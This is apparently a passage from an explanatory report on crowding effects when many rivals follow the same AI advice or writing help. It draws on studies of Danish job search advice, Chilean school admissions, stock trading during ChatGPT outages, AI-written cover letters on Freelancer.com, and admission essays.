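Similar advice is most harmful when it is wrong, because a second opinion from another assistant may contain the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The same pattern appeared when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. If several assistants wrongly describe a course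 as easy to get into, students who check one against another will become more confident in the mistake.

The evidence closest to careers advice is in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026). They asked 11 models for their top five recommendations on what to study, which career to pursue, where to invest and what business to start. An option related to AI appeared in 75% of the lists and was usually first when it appeared. It was in nearly every study list and 61% of the career lists. This shows that the models favor some options in decisions where rivals can crowd each other. It doesn't prove that they would send applicants to the same vacancy, because the questions contained no personal profile and "AI" covers many different jobs.

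### An audit of one assistant

To find out what a particular assistant does in a particular contest, an auditor needs made-up users who resemble the real rivals, because none of these studies can show it.

1. Write the profiles. Use past applicants' grades, interests, budgets and locations, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Word the requests in several ways, as Trabelsi and colleagues did by writing five versions of each question.
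2. Ask repeatedly. Start a new conversation each time, with memory switched off, and use the product that applicants use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of shopping advice, tested the ChatGPT and Gemini consumer products separately from the programming interfaces to the same models, rather than assuming that they behave alike. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) found that switching on web search changed which doctors and other providers the assistant recommended.
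3. Record the recommendation and ignore the prose. If the assistant gives a list, record the first choice and the whole list. The overlap between two lists is the number of options they share divided by the number of different options in both. Two lists of three with two options in common have an overlap of 2/4, or 50%.
4. Count the recommendations for each option and compare them with the places available.

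Suppose 300 people with broadly similar records will ask an assistant which of five local apprenticeships to apply for. Each will apply to one, and nobody else will apply. The auditor writes 60 profiles and submits each five times, which gives 300 answers.

| Apprenticeship | Recommended first | Places | Filled if all follow | Turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 186 | 60 | 60 | 126 |
| B | 72 | 50 | 50 | 22 |
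| C | 30 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| D | 9 | 40 | 9 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 40 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 240 | 152 | 148 |

The agreement rate is 45%, but the comparison with places is more informative. With 300 applicants and 240 places, 60 people must miss out whatever the advice. Here 148 miss out, 88 more than necessary, while 88 places at C, D and E stay empty.

This result assumes that everyone follows the advice. If take-up, the share of people who act on a recommendation, is only a third, the assistant sends 62 people to A, which has 60 places. Whether A is then overcrowded depends on where the other 200 apply.

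If the assistant gives almost the same answer each time it sees a given profile, the 300 answers contain little more information than 60. The 62% share for A then has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, instead of the 5 or 6 that 300 independent answers would give. The auditor would gain more precision by adding profiles than by repeating the same ones.

### False alarms

Similar people may rightly get similar advice. If A accepts applicants without a science qualification and the others don't, the assistant should send everyone who lacks one to A. To estimate how much of the concentration is justified, the auditor can ask an experienced careers adviser to read the same 60 profiles without seeing the assistant's answers. If the adviser considers A the best fit for 20 of them, suitability explains about 100 of the 186 recommendations but not the rest. Even those 100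 are too many for A's 60 places. If A had offered 200 places, all 186 recommendations could have been followed without overfilling it, though some might still have been poor advice.

Testers can also change one detail that should matter. An applicant who can't travel to A should get different advice than an otherwise identical applicant who can. If the assistant recommends A to both, it is probably doing so by default.

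A human comparison needs some care because people crowd into popular options even without AI. Records of where similar applicants applied before assistants became common would make a good baseline. Answers bought from online workers may not be suitable, since Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some and suspected that AI had written most of them.

### False comfort

An audit that compares the text of the answers can miss uniform advice. Qiu, Hu and colleagues compared 18 current models and found that they expressed similar content in different words, with especially distinctive openings and closings. One applicant might read that A "plays to your strengths" and another that it is "a practical first step", and both then apply to A. Comparing texts does make sense for cover letters and application essays, because the wording is part of what the selector judges.

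Two users can also get different first choices from lists that contain the same options. If one user gets A, B and C and another gets C, A and B, a count of first choices shows two different recommendations, but the users will compete for all three options if they both apply to everything on their lists.

Finally, a low agreement rate does not guarantee that there is room for everyone. If an assistant spreads 300 users evenly over ten options, the agreement rate is just under 10%, lower than the rate among people in the picking arm of the experiment. But each option then receives 30 applicants, and an option may have only three places.

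## Measuring what happens when many rivals follow one recommendation

An audit of an assistant's answers shows what it recommends, but not what happens to the people it advises. Comparing users with non-users can mislead when the two groups are competing, as the cover-letter example showed. A trial in which researchers choose at random whom to advise can mislead for the same reason.

### Why a small trial can mislead

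Suppose a town has 100 job seekers, 40 warehouse vacancies and 20 care home vacancies. All 100 people apply only for the warehouse jobs. An assistant then begins to recommend care work, and everyone who gets the recommendation switches to it.

| People advised | Advised people who get a job | Others who get a job | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40% | 40 |
| 10 | 100% | 44% | 50 |
| 50 | 40% | 80% | 60 |
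| 90 | 22% | 100% | 30 |
| 100 | 20% | – | 20 |

A trial that advises 10 people finds a benefit of 56 percentage points, which fairly describes what the advice did for those 10. If the town then gives everyone the same advice, only 20 people find work, half as many as with no advice.

A trial that advises 50 people goes wrong in the other direction, making the advice look harmful when it has put 20 more people in jobs. The advised people are as likely to get a job as they were before, at 40%, while the others' chances have doubled to 80% because the queue for warehouse work is shorter. Comparing the two groups therefore makes it look as if the advice halves a person's chance of getting a job.

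A two-stage trial can separate these effects. Researchers first choose at random what share of people to advise in each town, with some towns getting no advice. Then they choose at random which people to advise within each town. They can compare advised people in lightly and heavily advised towns, do the same for unadvised people, and compare both groups with people in the towns that got no advice.

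### The Danish experiment

*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) reports a two-stage trial on all 92,098 people who were registered as unemployed and receiving unemployment benefits in Denmark on 17 March 2019. Danish benefit recipients must log in to the public employment service's website at least once a week. The researchers put a dashboard on each person's main page and varied the two information cards on it.

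One card gave the number of vacancies within 50 km in the occupations that the person had listed in their search profile. Another recommended up to three alternative occupations, chosen from those that unemployed people in a listed occupation had most often moved into between 2013 and 2016. Some people saw the vacancy card, some saw the recommendations and some saw both. The control group saw only general information about the website.

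The dashboard was much simpler than a chatbot, but it gave people with similar profiles similar advice. Its advice varied a little because at each login it picked one of the person's listed occupations at random and based its recommendations on that.

The researchers divided Denmark's 98 municipalities into three groups. In 10, nobody got advice, in 44 each job seeker had a 60% chance of getting it, and in the other 44 the chance was 90%. Because people also look for work in neighboring areas, the researchers measured each person's exposure as the share of job seekers who got advice in that person's municipality and the ones bordering it. This share ranged from 10% to 91%. They followed everyone's employment records for 12 months, ending just before Denmark's first Covid lockdown.

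In a simple comparison of advised and unadvised people across the whole country, none of the three versions made people noticeably more likely to find a job. After a year, those who saw the vacancy card had worked 2.2% more hours and earned 1.9% more than the control group. The recommendations raised earnings in the first six months, but the gain had faded by the end of the year. Seeing both cards had no detectable effect.

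The results change a lot when split by the share of people who were advised. The table, calculated from the paper's estimates, gives the difference in a year's earnings, in Danish kroner, between advised and unadvised people in the same type of area.

| Share of local job seekers with advice | Vacancy card | Recommended occupations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | +12,374 | +12,746 | +11,415 |
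| 50–75% | +2,985 | +1,213 | +63 |
| Over 75% | −733 | −2,014 | −867 |

Average earnings over the year were about 146,000 kroner, so either card alone raised them by 8.5% to 8.7% where no more than half of job seekers had advice, and raised working hours by about 9.5%. In the middle row, only the gain from the vacancy card is statistically distinguishable from zero. None of the estimates in the bottom row is, so they show no advantage for advised people over unadvised ones, and the minus signs are not evidence that advised people did worse.

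The size of the gains is not certain to the decimal place. In an undated summary for IZA World of Labor, the same four researchers say only that hours and earnings rose by more than 5%, though they report the same pattern. The researchers also checked whether the areas already differed before the trial by looking at people who were unemployed in March 2018, a year earlier. Those people's earnings had no significant relationship with the share of job seekers who would later get advice in their area.

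### How many people to advise

Altmann and colleagues also estimated the effect of each additional advised person, with a straight-line model:

change in earnings = αD + γT + δDT.

D is 1 for a person who gets advice and 0 for one who doesn't, and T is the share of local job seekers who get advice. For the recommended occupations, α is 18,412 kroner, γ is 7,915 and δ is −26,198. Someone who gets advice when almost nobody else does earns 18,412 kroner more than they would without it. Each rise of ten percentage points in T lowers an advised person's earnings by 1,828 kroner and raises an unadvised person's by 792 kroner.

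These numbers also give a rough idea of the benefit to job seekers as a whole. If a share s of them get the recommendations, each of those people gains 18,412 − 18,283s and each of the others gains 7,915s. The average over everyone is

26,327s − 26,198s².

On these estimates, advising half of the job seekers does them far more good in total than advising all of them. The average gain is highest, at about 6,600 kroner or 4.5% of earnings, when the share advised, s, is about one half. When s is 1, the average gain is only 129 kroner.

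The calculation assumes a straight line fits up to 100%, though no area went above 91%. The gain to unadvised people could also be due to chance (p = 0.079). Without that gain, the best share is still about half, but the average gain at that share falls to about 4,600 kroner.

A service that limits its advice can target it instead of choosing recipients at random. Altmann and colleagues suggest giving each type of advice mainly to the people who benefit from it. In the lightly advised areas, the recommendations raised working hours about four times as much for people whose listed occupations had few vacancies per job seeker as for people with better prospects. The vacancy card helped the longer-term unemployed most.

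### Whether advised people competed with each other

The researchers think the gains vanished because advised people were applying for similar vacancies. To test this, they used the applications that benefit recipients must register on the website to calculate the number of applications per vacancy in the occupations each person applied to.

When hardly anyone else had advice, people who saw the recommendations applied to occupations with roughly half as many applications per vacancy as those the control group chose. This advantage shrank as more people got advice. In the areas where advice was most common, the estimates suggest that advised people faced slightly more competition than the control group.

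That fits the explanation, but the evidence is weaker than it is for earnings. Most of the change came from the control group, who faced less competition as other people moved away. For people who saw the recommendations, competition rose only a little with the share advised, and the rise could be due to chance. The data also cover occupations rather than single vacancies, so they can't show whether two advised people applied for the same post.

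The control group sent 26.5% of its applications to occupations that the dashboard would have recommended, and people who saw the recommendations sent 27.1%. It is puzzling that such a small shift came with a gain of almost 9% in earnings. Registered applications may miss much of people's search, since the rules require only about two a week. The trial is strong evidence that the advice became less useful to each person as more people received it. Crowding is the most likely reason, but the applications alone don't prove it.

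### Why the losses fell on different people in France

Before the Danish trial, Crépon and colleagues (2013) used a two-stage design to study job placement help in France and found displacement, meaning that people who received help gained partly at the expense of people who did not. Altmann and colleagues looked for the same harm in Denmark and found none. If anything, job seekers without advice did slightly better when more of their neighbors had it.

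A likely reason is that placement help can make someone a stronger candidate, as in an effort contest, while the Danish dashboard changed where people applied, as in a crowding contest. Neither trial tested this explanation directly. But the contrast shows why a provider needs to follow both users and non-users, since a study that looked only for harm to non-users would have found no problem with the Danish dashboard.

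### University applications in China

The free assistants on China's internet platforms advise students in a system where applicants can lose out if too many choose the same places. Students take a national exam, the gaokao, and in most provinces learn their score and provincial rank before they apply. Universities set aside a number of places for each province. Each student submits a list of choices, and a computer takes the students in order of score and gives each the first choice on their list that still has room. The score of the last student admitted to a choice becomes its cutoff.

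Because the previous year's cutoffs are public, an assistant can compare them with a student's rank and recommend courses that look safe, ambitious or about right. But those cutoffs depended on where last year's students applied.

Suppose a course has 50 places for one province. Last year, none of the province's top 9,000 students chose it, but one in every 20 ranked below them did, so the places ran out at rank 10,000. This year, a popular assistant recommends the course to students ranked below 9,000th, and one in every 10 chooses it, so the places run out at rank 9,500. A student ranked 9,800th, who seemed comfortably within last year's cutoff, misses out.

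That student moves down to the next choice on the list, which may do little harm in provinces that allow dozens of choices. It does more harm if the same assistant recommended the other choices, because their cutoffs may have risen too. If every choice is full, the student has to wait for a later round and choose from the places left.

Other courses lose applicants to the crowded one, so their cutoffs fall and some students get in with lower scores than usual. The number of places is fixed, so identical lists mostly change who gets which one. The loss comes from students who end up on less suitable courses or miss a place they would have got with a more varied list.

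So far this is a prediction from the admission rules. No published study appears to have measured how much AI assistants have moved any cutoff in China. A provider could start by checking its own records to see whether cutoffs rose most on the courses it recommended most. A match would not prove that the recommendations raised the cutoffs, since a course can become popular for many reasons, but a provider that found no relationship could worry less.

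### School and college applications in Chile

The best evidence on large-scale admissions advice comes from Chile, and it is more encouraging than the Danish result. Chile assigns children to publicly funded schools through a central system, in which each family ranks the schools it wants. The system first considers each child for their top choice, and a school with too many applicants provisionally keeps those with the highest priority. The others move to their next choice, where they may displace someone with lower priority, and this continues until nobody has to move. A child whose listed schools are all full gets no place in that round.

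Families often misjudge this risk. Neilson (2026), in *AI Supported Digital School Choice*, reports that Chilean families' beliefs about their chances of admission were off by 32 percentage points. The application website now calculates the risk as a family fills in the form. If the risk is high, the site warns the family and suggests other schools.

In tests in Chile and the United States, 22% more applicants added schools after receiving this feedback. Among those who added schools because of it, the risk of getting no place fell by 58%. A similar tool in Tacna, Peru, reduced the risk by 8 to 12 percentage points, but one in Manta, Ecuador, had little or no effect. Neilson attributes the result in Manta to fewer nearby schools and weaker outreach to families.

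These gains could have come at other families' expense, or disappeared once everyone had the tool. *Spillover and Congestion Effects of Large-Scale Information Interventions* (Allende, Neilson and Ochoa, 2025) tested for this by randomizing which families and which whole local markets received advice. Advising entire markets further reduced the number of children without a place, and the study found no harmful congestion or negative spillovers. It is still in progress, so its results may change.

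The evidence for college applicants is similar. Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*, gave applicants personalized information about programs and their chances of admission. Among students who previously had no match, the probability of getting a place rose by 44%. In an earlier version of the paper, Larroucau and colleagues (2025) report that substantial gains remained when the service was scaled up. They evaluated the larger service by encouraging some applicants to use it. This method measures the benefit to people who respond to the encouragement, but it doesn't by itself show whether anyone else lost a place.

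The difference between Chile and Denmark probably has several causes. Chile's warnings about admission chances took demand into account, so they steered families away from crowded schools, whereas the Danish recommendations were based on where people had found work years before. A Chilean family could also add a safer school at the bottom of its list without giving up its favorite. Finally, some schools must have had empty seats for the extra children, since otherwise the warnings could only have changed which children missed out.

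But publishing every fact about demand and capacity may not always be best. *Congestion and Information Design in Matching Markets* (Escobar and Montes, 2025) shows that full transparency about the number of seats is not the best policy in a model of a large school market with the same kind of assignment system. Nobody has tested that result on real families as directly as the Chilean warnings were tested, but it is a reason to test the exact information an assistant will give rather than assume that more is better.

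### How common buying raises the price

Traders who follow the same advice can worsen the price for one another within minutes. Suppose sellers offer 1,000 shares of a small company at £10.00, another 1,000 at £10.10, and so on in steps of 10p. The shares are worth £10.15. An assistant correctly tells its users that the shares are cheap, and each user who follows the advice buys 100.

| Followers, in order of purchase | Price per share | Gain or loss for each follower |
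|---|---|---|
| First 10 | £10.00 | +£15 |
| Next 10 | £10.10 | +£5 |
| Next 10 | £10.20 | −£5 |
| Next 10 | £10.30 | −£15 |
| Last 10 | £10.40 | −£25 |

The advice is right about the company, but the result depends on how many people follow it. If 20 do, they gain £200 between them. If 50 do, they lose £250 between them, and the money goes to the people who sold to them.

The result depends on when it is measured. Just after the last purchase, the shares trade at £10.40, and at that price none of the 50 has lost anything. The losses appear only once the price settles back to £10.15. A provider that judged its recommendations by the price an hour later might therefore conclude that its advice had worked, even though it cost most of its users money. In a heavily traded share, 50 small orders would hardly move the price, and the problem would arise only with a much larger crowd.

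### What happens to trading when ChatGPT goes down

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) looks for this kind of crowding in the US stock market. It uses 21 full outages of ChatGPT during trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For each outage, it compares trading in five-minute periods with trading in the same stocks at the same times on the previous five trading days. The final sample covers 2,340 stocks.

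Trading volume among retail investors (private individuals) fell by 5.6% during the ChatGPT outages, so some were evidently using ChatGPT to trade. Measures of disagreement among investors rose, and prices of different stocks moved together less. The strongest common pattern in the market explained 11.4% of price movements during outages, compared with 17.0% at normal times. He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike.

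The evidence that AI assistants make retail traders buy or sell the same things is less direct. During outages, the balance between retail buying and selling varied more, but how one-sided it was on average did not detectably change.

He then tested whether the similar trading reflected good information, in which case the price movements that followed should last, or overreaction, in which case they should reverse. When ChatGPT was available, heavy retail selling predicted a brief price movement that reversed within days, which is consistent with overreaction. There was no such reversal after retail buying. The study therefore supports the idea of a crowd trading at bad prices, but for sellers rather than for the buyers in the example above.

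Trading was also slightly cheaper during the outages. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed by 2.5%, and the part of price volatility common to the whole market fell by 27.5%. A wider gap and higher volatility are costs for everyone who trades, including people who have never asked a chatbot for advice.

The study has no data on what anyone asked ChatGPT, what it answered or which accounts used it. Some investors may have switched to another assistant during an outage, in which case the study understates the effect of AI as a whole.

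Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, also used ChatGPT outages and found that AI-assisted trading makes stock prices more informative in the long run. Both findings can be true, since an assistant may help investors understand companies over months while making them overreact over a few days. A third possibility is that assistants mostly repeat existing market sentiment. Professor Wu, who studied retail investors' questions to AI, told CUHK Business School that it echoes existing sentiment, although users who trust the answers could still push a price up by acting on them. Outages help separate the assistant's effect from that sentiment, because they remove the assistant at moments that have little to do with investors' mood.

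### Simulated traders

Simulations let researchers test situations that no real market offers, such as one in which every trader uses the same model. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, set up markets with 15 AI traders and announced that a company was issuing new shares. The traders placed only buy orders when all 15 used a model called Mistral, and only sell orders when all 15 used Qwen. In markets split evenly among three models, with five traders using each, all the orders were on the same side in just 4 of 30 cases.

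A mixture of models gives less protection than this suggests, because not every trader acts on every piece of news. In another test, the researchers changed only how a layoff announcement was presented. Mistral made up a third of the traders throughout, but its share of the orders rose from 17.5% with the factual version to 57.4% with a more explanatory one. Regulators could not have detected this change by counting the models in use.

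These were small models, and the researchers designed the markets so that prices could hardly move. The results therefore show what AI traders try to do, but not what it costs them. They also provide little evidence about people who read an assistant's advice and then decide for themselves.

In a simulation reported in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), the portfolios of institutions using AI became 58% more alike, compared with 19% for other institutions. The results appear under a heading about investors' official filings, but the portfolio weights are synthetic, generated to match general features of the real filings. The figures therefore aren't evidence of what real funds have done.

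### Choosing a way to measure

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Advise a few people at random | Whether the advice helps those few | What happens when many follow it |
| Vary the share advised by area | Gains and losses for advised and unadvised people | Effects in a contest with one national pool |
| Compare outages with normal times | Short-run effects of a real assistant on a whole market | What individual users asked, heard and did |
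| Simulate the users | Extreme cases, such as everyone using one model | How real people respond |

A two-stage trial gives the most complete answer, but it needs many largely separate contests, such as those in different local job markets or school districts. It wouldn't work for a European fellowship with a single pool of applicants, because advising more people in Spain changes the odds for people in Poland. For a contest like that, a provider may have to combine a small trial with a simulation of what would happen if everyone took the advice.

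A control group is also hard to keep away from AI now that anyone can use another company's assistant. A provider can still vary one part of its own advice, for example by naming particular vacancies in some areas and only describing suitable types of work in others. The trial would then measure the effect of naming vacancies rather than the effect of AI in general.

A trial's length can change its results. In Denmark, the differences in competition between advised and unadvised job seekers were smaller over 12 months than over the first four weeks, perhaps because job seekers noticed the competition and applied elsewhere. A trial that stopped after a month would have missed this narrowing and most of the effect on earnings.

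## Measuring what happens when every rival has writing help

The advice in Denmark and Chile changed where people applied. Help with a cover letter or essay changes what the selector reads about an applicant, so choosing well may become harder when many rivals use it.

### How a costly letter reveals ability

Suppose a company has 10 places and 100 applicants, 20 of whom would be good at the job. A place is worth 8 hours of work to each applicant. A letter that deals with the details of the job takes a capable applicant 1 hour to write and anyone else 5 hours, because capable applicants already understand the work.

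If only the 20 capable applicants write such letters, the company chooses among them and each has a 50% chance of a place. That chance is worth 4 hours to them, and the letter takes 1. If one of the other 80 also wrote a letter, their chance would be 10 in 21, which is worth about 3.8 hours, but the letter would take them 5. So the other 80 don't write letters, and the company can tell who is capable without testing anyone. The economist Michael Spence described this kind of signaling in 1973. The letter works because capable applicants can write it in less time, even if it contains nothing useful.

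Now suppose an assistant writes the same letter for anyone in five minutes. All 100 applicants send one, so the company has to choose at random, and on average only 2 of its 10 recruits are capable. The company is worse off, and so are the capable applicants, whose chances fall from 50% to 10%. Everyone else's chances rise from zero to 10%. Applicants as a group do slightly better than before, because the places are worth the same and they spend about 8 hours in total on letters instead of 20.

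Letters can reveal interest in the same way. Someone who badly wants a job will spend an hour on the application, while someone sending out fifty probably won't. If an assistant tailors all fifty, the two applicants look equally keen.

### Three effects to measure separately

The first effect is that applicants' gains cancel out, as in the Tullock model. Their ranking doesn't change, so the selector can still pick out the best. A two-stage trial can measure this effect.

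Letters can also become more alike. If help improves weak letters more than strong ones, the differences between applicants' letters shrink, and chance decides more of the outcomes. An auditor can measure this by comparing the letters rivals send for the same vacancy.

Finally, selectors may stop relying on letters and use other evidence, such as grades or past jobs. This changes who wins and affects even applicants who have never used an assistant. To measure this effect, researchers need selectors' decisions from before and after writing help became common.

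Comparing texts can miss the most important loss, that of information about the writers' ability. A hundred letters may differ a great deal in ways unrelated to ability.

### An AI letter writer on Freelancer.com

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, measured these effects on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers from around the world apply. On 19 April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes a cover letter tailored to a job. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers could not see who had access or which letters the tool had written. Cui and colleagues examined 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. The average job attracted 51 applicants.

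The researchers measured tailoring by how much a letter's distinctive words overlapped with the job description's, on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated the tool's effect with a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change among workers without access to the tool from the change among workers with it. If tailoring rose by 0.03 among workers with access and by 0.01 among those without, the estimate would be 0.02. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

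OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the website's tool arrived, and workers with access to the tool might also have taken up GPT-4 faster. Cui and colleagues assumed that any such difference had settled by then. On that assumption, access raised tailoring by 0.021, or 0.16 standard deviations, from an average of 0.109. Using the tool had about eight times the effect of having access, since many people with access didn't use it. Workers who had previously written generic letters improved the most, so the tool narrowed the gap between weak and strong writers.

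The benefit to those workers is less certain. Access appeared to raise the chance of a callback by 5.2%, from 7.4% to about 7.8%, where a callback is a private conversation that the employer starts before choosing whom to hire. But that estimate does not hold if the two groups were already following slightly different trends before the tool arrived.

Cui and colleagues also compared the whole market before and after the launch. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the correlation with job offers disappeared. This comparison has no unaffected group, so it is worse than the first at separating the tool's effect from the effects of GPT-4 and anything else that changed in the same months.

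Cui and colleagues found that a well-tailored letter brought less advantage at every level of tailoring, so the drop doesn't appear to be just a result of letters bunching at the top of the scale, where a little more tailoring makes no difference. Employers seem to have trusted letters less. Those who had hired on the site in the previous three months discounted tailoring by about half, and the others by just over a quarter.

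Workers who did not use the tool also lost out. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36% for their letters, compared with 70% for letters from the tool. Some of these workers may have used ChatGPT instead, but those who still wrote every word themselves also got less credit for tailoring their letters.

Meanwhile, the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which reflects past jobs and reviews on the site, grew 22% stronger. That favors established workers over newcomers, who have no reviews yet. Neither pay nor the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished project changed noticeably. So if the tool helped its users get more callbacks, other applicants probably got fewer.

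Users of the tool sent three-quarters of their letters within a minute of clicking on it. A given worker was more likely to win a job when they had spent longer editing the letter, but they may have spent longer editing letters for the jobs that suited them best.

### What changed between 2021 and 2024

Qiu, Yu and Xu's model predicted that strong enough AI would leave performance unrelated to ability, but their competition data ended before ChatGPT's release. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024, a period that spans the release. Each application consists of a letter and a price.

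A language model scored the letters from 0 to 18, mainly on whether they showed that the worker had read and understood the posting. Galdin and Silbert measured a worker's effort by the time between opening the posting and applying, which averaged only a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

In that period the letters worked much as Spence's theory predicts. Letters scored higher when workers spent longer on the application, and workers with higher-scoring letters were more likely, once hired, to finish the job and receive five stars. A letter one standard deviation better raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the asking price by $26, when the average asking price was $149.

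By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth only $15. Letters no longer predicted a five-star job, and among letters written with the website's tool, those that took longer to write scored lower. A minute and a half of a programmer's attention had been enough to make a letter informative, and AI could easily replace that attention.

The letters' average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5, and the standard deviation rose from 3.0 to 4.6, so on this measure the letters differ more than before. The executive who told Fortune that recruiters can no longer tell applicants apart may still be right about the applicants. The variation between letters may now depend mostly on who used which tool.

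The number of applications per job also more than doubled, from 29 to 63, so each application was less than half as likely to succeed. These are simple comparisons across three and a half years, and other things besides AI changed in that time.

### Simulating a market without informative letters

Nobody records workers' ability directly, so Galdin and Silbert used a structural model to estimate whether employers were hiring less able people after ChatGPT. Such a model describes how workers and employers make their choices, with its numerical values estimated from real data.

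1. In the model, each worker has a certain ability and a certain cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the letter. Able workers find the effort easier. Employers see the price, the letter and details such as reputation and country.
2. Galdin and Silbert used the prices, effort and hiring decisions from before ChatGPT to work out which abilities and costs would explain the workers' choices, and how much employers would pay for ability.
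3. They then removed the information in the letters, let the workers choose new prices and recorded whom the employers hired.

In this simulated market, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Reputation was a poor substitute for letters, because it and everything else employers could still see explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Able workers also tended to have higher costs, so they were hired less when employers chose more by price. Workers with both high ability and high costs saw their chances of being hired fall by 24%.

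The table keeps these results apart from what Galdin and Silbert measured.

| | Measured after ChatGPT | Simulated without informative letters |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a better letter | $15, down from $26 | None, by assumption |
| Share of jobs filled | 3% lower | 1.5% lower |
| Average winning price | 4.6% lower | 4.9% lower |
| Hiring rate of the top fifth by ability | Not observed | 19% lower |
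| Hiring rate of the bottom fifth by ability | Not observed | 14% higher |

The similar falls in price give the model some support but don't confirm it. The measured column also reflects every other change in the market, while the simulation changes only the letters. The simulation is also an extreme case, because real employers still gave letters some weight in 2024, though they may have been wrong to do so because the letters no longer predicted good work.

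Workers as a group were 4% worse off in the simulation, while employers were slightly better off because they paid less. In the example with 10 places, the company lost. The results differ because workers on Freelancer.com compete on price, which compensates employers for choosing less well. A university or research funder doesn't pay less when it picks a weaker candidate.

### When writing help raised hiring

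The best experimental evidence on writing help looks much more favorable. In *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) worked with a large online labor market to offer writing software to a random half of 480,948 people who were signing up. The software underlines mistakes and suggests corrections to spelling, grammar and style. An earlier version, by van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), gives the details; Wiles was then publishing as van Inwegen.

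About 195,000 of these people completed a profile and got the site's approval. In their first month, employers hired 3.1% of those without help and 3.3% of those with it, an increase of 8%. The true increase could plausibly be between 3% and 13%. People with help didn't apply for more jobs or ask for more money, so their better résumés seem to explain the increase.

Employers gave almost the same average rating to hired applicants who had writing help (8.84 out of 10) as to those who didn't (8.835). If good writing had been mainly a sign of ability, the help should have led employers to hire less able people, and some would have been disappointed. Wiles and colleagues conclude that clear writing makes it easier for employers to see what an applicant can do.

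This result doesn't show whether everyone would gain if everyone had help, because two different explanations would produce the same percentages. If employers were going to hire a fixed number of these newcomers, 3.2% would have found work whether nobody had help or everybody did. The gap between 3.3% with help and 3.1% without it would come entirely from jobs that moved from one half to the other. Alternatively, employers who could read the résumés more easily might have filled jobs that they would otherwise have left empty. In that case, the people without help lost nothing, and helping them too would have raised their rate to 3.3%.

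The researchers say they can't measure this displacement. They expect it to have been small because newcomers compete mostly with established workers, and they suggest that some loss to those workers might even be welcome. A two-stage trial across job categories could show how much of the gain remains after displacement.

The results may also differ from those of the other two studies because the kind of help was different. A spelling checker makes an applicant's own experience easier to read, while a tool that reads the job posting and writes the letter supplies the understanding that the employer was looking for in the applicant. No experiment has compared the two in one market, but a provider that wants to help users without leaving selectors worse informed has more reason to be confident in the spelling checker.

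### Admission essays

University applicants can't compete on price, and many have no work history for selectors to judge them by. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analyzed 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Applicants wrote five essays and, from 2023, had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI.

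In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants nevertheless submitted at least one essay that GPTZero, a commercial detector, classified with high confidence as mainly AI-written. The detector flagged almost none of the essays from before ChatGPT, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the figure. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones.

Essay quality rose after ChatGPT's release, especially for international applicants. Grammar, style and clarity improved a lot, while content improved less. But in the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission, after Isley and colleagues adjusted for about 400 other characteristics. AI users submitted 2.3 such essays on average, so their chances were about 3.5 points lower. Their chances were about 6 points lower than those of other applicants with equally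 good essays.

These results are observational, and people who let AI write their essays may differ from other applicants in ways that the files don't record. But it is plausible that admissions officers mark down essays they think AI wrote. Five officers judged a mixture of human and AI-written essays. Given one of each kind, they would have picked out the AI-written essay about 70% of the time, clearly better than chance. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers allowed for quality.

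So the international applicants whose writing gained most from AI were also the most exposed to the penalty. Any places they lost probably went to other applicants. The penalty might be smaller at a university that permits AI.

Isley and colleagues measured the quality of the essays, not their similarity, so it is less clear how alike the essays have become. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) cites research suggesting that AI-assisted essays converge on the stories that institutions favor and lose what is unusual about the applicant. That would make an admissions officer's job harder even if every essay were honest.

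### Grant proposals

Researchers have measured both the similarity and the success of grant proposals. For *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), Qian, Wen and colleagues obtained about 5,700 confidential proposals, including unsuccessful ones, from two large American universities. The proposals went to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funders of basic and medical research. Qian and colleagues also used the public summaries of about 131,000 grants that the two agencies had awarded.

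They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each summary AI had written or revised. Then they measured how much each summary differed in meaning from the work the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the summaries from least to most distinctive. They compared each scientist's projects only with one another, to avoid comparing different kinds of scientist.

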